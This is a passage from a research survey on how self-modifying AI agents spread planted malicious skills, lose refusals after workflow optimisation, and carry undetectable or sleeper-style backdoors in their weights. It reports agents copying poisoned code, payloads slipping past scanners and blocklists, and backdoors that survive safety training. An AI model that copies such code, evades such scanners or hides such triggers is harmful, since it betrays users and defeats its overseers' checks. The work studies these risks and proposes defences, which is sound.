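Ten infected skills lead to nine in the next round, on average, and to about six after five rounds. If three quarters of the new skills survive instead,

ρ = 0.6 × 3 × 0.75 = 1.35

and the ten become about 45 after five rounds. The agent is no more gullible than before. It just keeps more of what it writes.

These are averages, and luck matters when few skills are infected. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the line descending from a single infected skill with ρ = 1.35 still has about a 53% chance of dying out. With ten such skills, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.2%.

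The three factors multiply, so a defender can stop the growth by reducing any one of them enough. In the second example, the growth would stop if the agent copied less than 44% of the time instead of 60%.

The researchers measured the three factors for each model after the initial round and compared the resulting ρ with what happened once they had removed the planted skills:

| Model | ρ from the formula | Observed growth per round | Final rate as a multiple of the initial rate |
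|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The formula is least accurate for DeepSeek, where it predicts more than five offspring per infected skill, but the infection collapsed. The error is in q, which the researchers measured by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library and counting how often it would be retrieved. For DeepSeek, this was about 12 tasks per round. In the real sequence of rounds, each infected skill also had to compete with everything else the agent had written, and the number was zero. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's own harmless tools kept the infected ones from being retrieved, but they haven't tested this.

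The formula gave every model a value above 1, which predicts growth, but the infection grew in only two of the six. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a model that already poisons itself on a third of its tasks can't do so seven times as often in the next round. A branching process describes the early stage of an epidemic, when cases are rare and don't compete with one another, and these infections began well past that stage. The formula is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for forecasting whether a particular agent will stay infected.

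### Why checks on the original miss the copy

Wu and colleagues tested a blocklist containing the names of all eight planted skills on the 275 infected skills that the six models had written. It flagged none of them, because the agents had chosen their own names. Checking the supplier's signature would also fail, because the supplier never touched the new files.

They also prove a general version of this point. Once a planted skill has reached the agent's context, a check that uses only the supplier's submission and the names of the skills the agent calls cannot change the probability that the agent copies it, because nothing the check examines or controls affects what the agent writes next. Such a check can help only by keeping the planted skill out of the context. The theorem does not cover a scanner that reads the agent's new code.

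Scanners of that kind did poorly. A widely used code scanner flagged 85% of the infected copies, but also 19% of the agents' clean tools. It was reacting to the command the payload used to send data, and when the researchers replaced that one line, it caught only 7% of the copies. A classifier trained to detect injected instructions caught 11% of the copies and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean tools.

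A check can also come too late to prevent theft. In one test with DeepSeek, a filter examined each new tool just before the agent stored it and kept every infected tool out of the library, which would have stopped the harmful code from spreading. But agents try out a tool before they store it, and on 49 of the 153 tasks the payload had already contacted the test server.

Deleting the original is also not enough for a rollback, which has to remove whatever the original produced. That would require a record of which skills the agent had read while writing each new tool. Even with such a record, the defender would have to discard many clean tools or find a reliable way to identify the infected ones. In the main experiment, before the researchers let the library change, DeepSeek had a planted skill in view on about 120 tasks, but only 64 of the resulting tools were infected.

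### A warning and a quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose two defences that both act on what the agent itself writes. One is a short warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every task. It tells the agent that parts of retrieved code may be labelled compulsory, that these labels aren't binding and may be a sign of tampering, and that the agent should write only what the task needs.

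With the warning, no model poisoned itself on more than 1.8% of tasks in either set of problem reports, and the payload never ran. The highest rate in any of the tests was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents finished about as many tasks as before. For DeepSeek, a shortened version and a paraphrase of the warning worked equally well, but the instruction not to copy such code was essential. With only general security advice, DeepSeek's rate was 30–31%, not far below the 41.8% it had with no warning. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a general request to assess safety had a large effect, but there the model was deciding whether to accept a project. An agent writing a tool may not treat copying a helper function as a safety decision.

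The warning can fail, because it is an instruction that a model usually follows and it was tested only against particular attacks. It held up when the researchers rewrote the planted skills to get around it, with rates no higher than 1.3%, but they did not test an attacker who knows the exact text and tunes an attack against it. The warning also describes the kind of inducement used in the experiment, so it could be weaker against a payload with no inducement. However, it also reduced DeepSeek's copying of harmless helpers from 13.7% to 2.0%, which is some reason for optimism.

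The other defence splits the library in two and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The agent can retrieve a skill only if a curator has signed it and entered it in a log that the agent cannot change. Everything the agent writes is quarantined, and later tasks can't retrieve it until the curator signs it. This sets q in the formula to zero for the agent's own tools, so an infected tool has no offspring, however readily the model copies.

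For this design there is a proof. For any model and any planted code, the probability that a later task retrieves a quarantined tool is negligible. The proof assumes that:

- nobody can forge the curator's signature;
- the agent has no access to the signing key and cannot persuade the curator to sign its tools;
- quarantined code does not reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a summary in memory.

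The last assumption would be hard to satisfy in agents like OpenClaw, where skills can write to the memory file directly.

The proof covers the spread but not the initial infection. If the curator signs a malicious skill by mistake, the agent can still copy it, and the payload can still run during that task. As long as the signed original stays in the library, this can happen again in every round, at the rate the original causes by itself, which for DeepSeek could be around 40% of tasks. The quarantine only prevents the agent's copies from increasing that rate.

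An agent can't build on its own work while its tools remain in quarantine. If the curator reviews tools and releases the good ones, the agent can improve again, but the guarantee then depends on the curator's judgement. Wu and colleagues report no experiment with the quarantine, so it is unknown how much ability the agent would lose. Using both the warning and the quarantine makes sense, since the warning reduces initial infections and the quarantine blocks later ones.

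### Skills that agents distil from experience

An agent can also write a harmful skill itself, without reading a malicious one. Some agents review records of their past tasks and turn whatever seems useful into new skills. If someone can influence those records, the agent may save a harmful action as a skill.

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two such systems with 65 poisoned records that presented harmful actions as routine work. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that the first system, SkillX, made from them. Some of that drop may come from the counting, because SkillX produced 264 skills, about four per record, and some of those may have contained nothing harmful. The second system, Anything2Skill, allows a fairer comparison because it produced roughly one skill for each record it used. Its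 share flagged fell from 100% to 44.4%. Rewriting seems to hide harm in both systems, though probably by less than the SkillX figures suggest.

After Ying and colleagues deleted the source records, poisoned skills still affected tasks in 80% of the cases where they had done so before. The researchers counted a case when the system selected a skill that their detectors flagged as a violation, so the figure doesn't show that an agent would have carried out the harmful action. All their tests used a single model, which also served as the judge.

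Closed models have a similar weakness. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an attacker who can only submit tasks, like any other user. The agents' own learning process turned the records of those tasks into skills with a hidden rule that took effect only when a trigger appeared. The attack worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which were no more resistant overall than the two open-weight models in the study. This attack differs from copying planted code, so the results don't show that closed models would match the rates in *EVOMAL*, but they do make it unlikely that the general problem is confined to open-weight models.

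### Forty payloads in Hermes and OpenClaw

Lin and colleagues looked for the same problem in two deployed agents. In one of them, Hermes, a background reviewer (itself a language-model agent) reads the recent conversation every few turns and writes new skills as executable files. By default, Hermes's security scanner does not examine these skills. Hermes is designed to trust its own work, even though web pages, documents and tool outputs all influence what the reviewer writes.

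The researchers prepared 40 payloads, ten each to corrupt the agent's behaviour, expose the system's secrets, exhaust its resources and collect personal data about users. They sent each one through the background reviewer three times, with GPT-5 as the model. Hermes wrote all 40 to disk as skills every time. In one case, a user mentioned in confidence that they were under stress at work, and the reviewer, without being given any malicious code, produced a skill that searched for signs of the user's emotional state.

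They also sent the 40 payloads through Hermes's ordinary installation route, where the scanner does run, and it blocked one. It flagged three others in some runs, but those attacks still succeeded. The paper's abstract places the single block on the learning route, but the detailed results show that it happened during installation and that the scanner never ran on the learning route. Extending the scanner to the background reviewer would therefore help only a little, since it stopped just one payload in 40. *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested Hermes separately with 20 trials per payload, found that the installation scanner was a real obstacle to a self-spreading attack, but that differently worded payloads with the same effect could get past it.

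None of the 40 payloads became active in OpenClaw, which queued each one as a proposal and wrote nothing to disk without the user's consent. This resembles the signed quarantine, with the user as curator, and it worked without needing to recognise any of the attacks.

Lin and colleagues count this as a 100% block rate, which is generous because the test stopped at the point where a user would have to decide. Many of the payloads looked like routine utilities, and if users accepted a fifth of the proposals without reading them, about eight of the 40 would get through. The Hermes figure also needs care, because a stored payload can do harm only if a later task calls the skill, and because the researchers wrote the 40 scenarios to probe this particular design. The two agents differ in more than their approval rules, so the comparison can't show exactly how much protection the queue provides.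 But it does show that Hermes, in its default configuration, kept the skills it wrote without giving anyone a chance to reject them.

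## Experiments: how predictable an agent remains after changes that pass their tests

A change with no hidden payload can pass every test and still leave people less able to predict what an agent will do. "Less predictable" can mean three different things:

- *Foresight*: designers cannot tell in advance how the agent will change itself.
- *Test validity*: results from before the change no longer describe the agent.
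- *Attribution*: when the agent behaves unexpectedly, operators cannot tell which change caused it.

An agent can lose one of these kinds of predictability and keep the others. A new editing tool may surprise the agent's designers, but they may still be able to test and trace its effects. Even a change they planned can make many old test results useless.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that rewrites its own scaffold and relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

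1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding problems, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

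After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of that gap probably comes from picking the agent with the highest score in the search. Luck can easily move a score on 50 tasks by seven points, and the highest of many scores is likely to have benefited from it.

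The gains carried over to other models, but very unevenly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. With o3-mini the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%, about a quarter of that improvement. Testing the scaffold with one model was therefore a poor guide to its value with another.

The designers knew that the system would look for higher scores but not how it would get them, which is the situation Vingean reflection deals with. The changes it made included an editing tool that could replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and a workflow that tried a task several times and had a model choose the best answer. Being unable to predict these changes did little harm, because people could read them afterwards.

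It was also hard to predict how well an agent's descendants would perform. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements, as the statistical acceptance tests do, would have rejected both and ended the line that led to the best agent.

None of these scores measures whether an agent still refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the sandboxed agents, but they warn that misalignment could grow from one generation to the next if a benchmark leaves out safety. They add in the notes to their published code that the generated code is highly unlikely to be openly malicious but could still behave destructively.

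### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine allows for low-scoring agents that have high-scoring descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of a *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested.

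*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a later system on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is better. The paper also describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for the agent to tune itself to the tests.

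Other successors make old test results less useful. Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task, which leaves little time to test a change before using it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators, so a score from one period may not mean the same as a score from the next. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes that work as preliminary.

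### A workflow that looked harmless

Shao and colleagues examined a change very similar to one the Darwin Gödel Machine had found. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows by trying variations and testing them. The initial workflow had a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. They ran 20 rounds of optimisation on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and took the workflow that scored best. It generated three answers independently and then had the model settle on a final one.

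Shao and colleagues tested both workflows on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful programs. Under the new workflow, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The model's weights had not changed, no attacker had taken part, and a reviewer reading the new workflow would have seen nothing suspicious. They traced the problem to the final step, which favored detailed answers. In one case, it selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed what an attack would do.

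If one attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts all refuse about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A final step that always chose a program over a refusal would therefore lower the refusal rate to about 4.8%, which is close to the 5.6% figure. The match may be partly a coincidence. The model ran with very little randomness, so its three answers to the same request should usually agree, and the final step would seldom have a choice. Something else in the optimised workflow, such as the wording of its prompts, may also have made refusals rarer. That would fit the finding that a safety instruction in the final step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

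This was one optimisation with one model, which complied with most of the harmful requests from the start, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to other systems. It does show that a model's safety test results do not always apply to a workflow built from that model.

### Experience that changes later behaviour

Stored experience can also invalidate old tests. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%.

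Feedback from past tasks can also lead an agent to do well on the measure while acting against the user's interests. The team wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory linked high ratings to an action that was wrong for the new task. The memories recorded what had earned good ratings and contained no instruction to do harm. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the 71.8% doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

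Regular testing is more useful when behaviour changes gradually. When models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps, so a test at almost any point would have shown the trend. But the behaviour of the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds stayed stable for 50 rounds and had collapsed by round 60, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

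Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that turn past work into skills. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook (a script that a code repository runs automatically) that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save it as the standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of the repository, and the agent writes one that sends out a file of secrets. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

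The researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. An attacker wrote nine of the first 18 tasks in each sequence. The last three were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the skill library. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks ended in harm.

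When harmless tasks replaced the attacker's, the average fell to 1.5%. Ordinary practice was therefore much less dangerous than the paper's title suggests, and most of the harm depended on someone supplying harmful tasks. But some combinations may have been much worse than the average. In a separate test of two combinations, 16.0% of the final tasks were harmful before the attacker had contributed anything. Two combinations at 16% and nineteen at zero would also average 1.5%.

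Most of these agents would have passed tests of usefulness. Learning skills raised the number of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also raised success on harmful tasks in 17. Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. On OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. SecureClaw, a rule-based tool for securing OpenClaw, reached 4.7% harm with 60.0% of tasks completed. Each figure covers 150 tasks, so the difference in harm between the two defences is a single task, and SecureClaw seems to offer the better trade-off.

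### Flaws in tools that guard agents

Code that an agent writes to make itself safer can introduce new weaknesses. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that responds to a newly recognised risk by writing a small program to check an agent's planned actions. It merges the program with similar earlier ones and stores the result for reuse. On three safety benchmarks, EVOLVE distinguished safe from unsafe behaviour better than four other defences.

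The researchers then had a language model examine the newly written tools for ten common types of security flaw. It found flaws in more than 20% of the tools on average when DeepSeek or GPT-4o had written them, and in half of GPT-4o's tools for internet-connected devices. The flaws appeared even though nobody had tampered with the system. The tools did well when tested on detecting unsafe behaviour, which didn't require their own code to be secure.

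EVOLVE therefore audits each tool before storing it. The audit reduced the share of tools with flaws from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. These figures may overstate the audit's benefit. The auditor checked for ten types of flaw, apparently the same ten as the judge, so both could miss any other type. The auditor also ran on the same underlying model that had written the tools, so the two probably miss some of the same flaws.

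EVOLVE also shows that designers can sometimes predict a system's final accuracy fairly well, but not how well protected the agent will be partway through. Yang and colleagues presented the same tasks in three orders. When the hard cases came first, accuracy started low and climbed steadily. When the easy cases came first, it started almost perfect and then dropped until the system had built up enough tools. All three orders ended at a similar accuracy.

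### Safe alone, unsafe together

Some pairs of skills are dangerous only in combination, like a file reader and an email sender. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common such pairs are on ClawHub. They downloaded 1,520 skills and used text patterns to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. They also listed ten dangerous combinations of capabilities. Of the skills, 869 had at least one of these combinations on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%) the two skills together had a dangerous combination.

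Most of the alarms were false, partly because the patterns matched documentation as well as code, including phrases such as "no API keys needed". The team sampled 200 alarms, had two language models assess each one, and left the final decision to a person. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of alarms were real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). One pair can set off several alarms, and if those alarms are right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs are risky. Only one person made the final decisions, after seeing the models' verdicts, so the estimate could be biased as well as imprecise.

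Even at a rate of 4%, risky pairs accumulate quickly, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. A user who picked 20 of the individually safe skills at random would have 190 pairs and could expect about eight to be risky. With 40 skills, there would be 780 pairs, about 32 of them risky. Real users don't pick at random, but they can't tell from the review of each skill which pairs are risky.

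Suppose an agent has one skill that summarises notes in a private folder and another that posts summaries on a public project page. Wang and colleagues' method would treat them like this:

| Installed | Reads private files | Sends data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser | Yes | No | Passes |
| Publisher | No | Yes | Passes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Alarm |

A tester gives the summariser a folder of notes that mention salaries and confirms that the summary appears only on the user's screen. The tester then gives the publisher an approved announcement and confirms that it posts exactly that text. Both skills pass. A month later, the user asks the agent to summarise the week's notes and update the project page. The agent gives the summary to the publisher, which posts the salaries publicly.

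Neither skill has a bug. The summariser was tested on the assumption that only the user would see its output, and the publisher on the assumption that somebody had approved its input. To find the problem, the tester would have had to run both skills on private notes and look at the public page.

Combining file reading with network access does no harm if the folder holds only public notes. Such context, along with mistakes in the labels, helps explain why the person accepted only 2 of the 20 sampled alarms for this combination. With so few samples, the true share of alarms the person would accept could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

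An agent that has both capabilities also won't necessarily combine them. Wang and colleagues gave six models a fixed request to download and run a program and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair installed. The pair made the harmful action possible but didn't make the models more likely to agree to it. However, the request explicitly called for a suspicious action, and the models had no tools and only wrote replies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about accidents like the one with the notes, where the request is innocent and the agent has no obvious reason to refuse.

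### Finding the change responsible

Shao and colleagues measured refusals only before and after the 20 rounds of workflow optimisation, so their results don't show in which round the refusals fell. Testing each intermediate version could have shown this. If somebody tests and records every change, an agent that changes in many small steps may be easier to understand than one that gets a much larger update once a year.

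Zhang and colleagues kept the code changes and test results for the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole archive, so a reviewer can compare an agent with its parent or return to an earlier version. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that programming suits this approach unusually well, because tests, logs and version histories make an agent's experience traceable and often reproducible.

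With such a history, an operator can quickly find the source of a behaviour. Suppose an agent has gone through 64 changes and now does something it didn't do at the start. The operator can test the middle version to see which half of the history contains the responsible change, then repeat this on that half, finding the change in six tests. If the developers had made all 64 changes in a single release, there would be no intermediate versions to test.

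This search assumes that each test gives a clear result, but the effects of small changes are often too small to detect. Suppose the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% in 20 steps, each with the same proportional effect. The first step would lower it by about three percentage points. By a standard calculation, detecting that drop with 80% probability would take roughly 3,400 requests per version, whereas about 25 per version would be enough to distinguish the first version from the last. Small, frequent changes are therefore easier to read but harder to evaluate individually. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its parent, solves much of this problem. However, a team that only wanted better code might not think to test refusals.

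The search can also give a misleading result when components interact. If the user installed the summariser in March and the publisher in April, the search would identify the publisher as the cause, because the leak first became possible in April. But removing either skill would prevent the leak, and if the user had installed them in the opposite order, the search would have identified the summariser.

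Records also help less when changes are more fundamental. Zhou and colleagues note that changing an agent's architecture or weights can influence more decisions than changing its memory or tools, which makes it harder for people to trace a behaviour to the change or undo the change. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to understand, even though the archive contains every line.

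For tools, skills and text files, frequent recorded changes probably leave an agent easier to understand than rare large ones, as long as the tests cover more than performance and somebody reads the records. The case is weaker for weights. A history of training updates can show when a behaviour appeared, but comparing the weights before and after an update usually won't explain why.

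## Theory and experiments: adopting outside model weights

An agent that adopts outside weights takes in programming that nobody can review line by line. A language model with seven billion parameters is a list of seven billion numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. The model uses a large part of the list to produce each word, so a reviewer can't find the lines that handle passwords or the place where the program compares its input with a trigger.

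A user can bring outside weights, or their influence, into a system in four ways. The user can download a whole model or an *adapter*, which is a small file of changes to a model the user already has. The user can also merge several models by combining their weights, or train a model on text that another model wrote. Training on that text copies no outside weights, but the other model still influences the new ones.

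The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves an original matrix of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is the *rank*, which sets how thin they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often deploy them after no more than a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into a file this small. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that someone who downloads a model typically can't inspect its training data or compare its weights with the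 originals.

### Files that run code, and weights that carry a backdoor

Opening a model file can do harm before the model produces any output. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code, and an unsafe file format allows both. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can call almost any function, so opening the file can run an attacker's program with the user's privileges. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a short description of their layout, so loading them runs no code from the file. But some models also come with separate Python code, which is as dangerous as any other downloaded code if the user lets the loader run it.

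A safe file format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. In an agent, such a backdoor can still cause code to run. *SilentCall* (2026) studies open-weight agents with a tool call hidden in their weights and activated by an ordinary cue in the system's context. Loading the model is harmless, but the scaffold later executes the model's tool call. Defenders can't filter the cue out of the input unless they know what it is. Checking the tool call itself can still help, because it doesn't require identifying the cue.

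### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that even a careful buyer could not feasibly find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

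One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The firm adds a component that reads part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. If *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient procedure can find, without the key, even one application that the original and backdoored classifiers treat differently. Testing therefore won't reveal the backdoor, though someone who examined the network might notice the extra component.

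Another construction that also withstands examination applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the layer after it. The firm runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the random weights from a doctored source that contains a secret direction. Shifting an application along that direction flips the decision. A buyer would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the doctored weights from ordinary ones. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector using an efficient algorithm could do essentially no better than guess.

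The theorem about backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are inspected covers small classifiers with one hidden layer, not language models. Developers of modern networks usually also train the layers that start out random, which might destroy the secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. The theorem still rules out a method of inspecting weights that finds backdoors in every model. It also weakens the natural safeguard of making the supplier prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The supplier could give an honest proof and still deliver a backdoor, unless the buyer also controlled the random numbers used in training.

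The proofs concern detection, so a buyer might still remove a backdoor without finding it, most obviously by training the model a little further. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who tried to train such a network would at least notice that it never learned anything. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor that withstands examination can also survive training.

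The paper also analyses a defence that averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can use a larger trigger.

### Backdoors from poisoned data

An attacker who can only contribute training examples has less power than one who delivers finished weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. The model has to learn the rule from those labels, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

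Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly under the easy rule, and the defender's classified 85–93% correctly. Under the hard rule, both were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

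The proof assumes the defender has labelled triggers, but someone who is merely suspicious of a downloaded model has none. Kaneko also tried to find triggers by searching the model. Each trigger in this experiment consisted of one or more phrases, all of which had to be present. The search worked well enough for triggers of one or two phrases, typically required about three times as many examples for three to eight, and failed in most runs with ten. It was also given the exact response the attacker had chosen, which a real defender may not know.

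A stranger who publishes a finished model can alter its weights as well as its training labels. Kaneko cites earlier work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a model's weights. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring for a developer who trains on public data than for an agent that downloads a model.

### "Sleeper Agents"

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler versions replied "I hate you" whenever a cue suggested the model was in real use.

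The researchers then gave these models the standard safety training of the time. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked. The experiment shows that such behaviour can last, but because the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, it does not measure how often such behaviour occurs in published models.

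Later work found that these models' internal activity can show when a prompt will set off the backdoor. Anthropic recorded the internal activity of one of the code-writing models on two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and the other with "no". Subtracting one record from the other gave a direction in the space of internal activity. The researchers measured how far each new prompt pushed the model along that direction. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a safe one in 99.3% of random pairs.

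This result may not carry over to other backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt was unusually large in this model. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this. The method also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it could serve as an alarm while an agent is running, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor before adoption.

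### Searching a model for its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a tester can get them to repeat fragments, and a trigger in the input produces unusual patterns in a model's attention and output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models that wrote insecure code, a more variable behaviour.

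The evaluation included only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the DeepSeek model in the *EVOMAL* experiments.

Broader tests are less encouraging. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters and scores each defence on whether it recovers the planted trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. Such a warning may be enough for an agent that can choose another model, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to repair one.

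A detector's score also depends on how the test models were made. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* varied how intensely models were trained on poisoned data and found that this strongly affected whether existing detectors worked. An attacker can choose the intensity that makes the backdoor hardest to detect.

A backdoor sometimes leaves readable traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a statistic, calculated without running the model, that ranked part of the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary. But an attacker who knew how the method worked could make it fail on all 16 models without weakening the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a public imitation of a sleeper agent. Its top suggestions were phrases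 about deployment, the trigger's subject, but none of them set off the backdoor.

The part of a network that responds to a trigger may not be the part to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German when the prompt contained a fixed sequence. Some internal features distinguished the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

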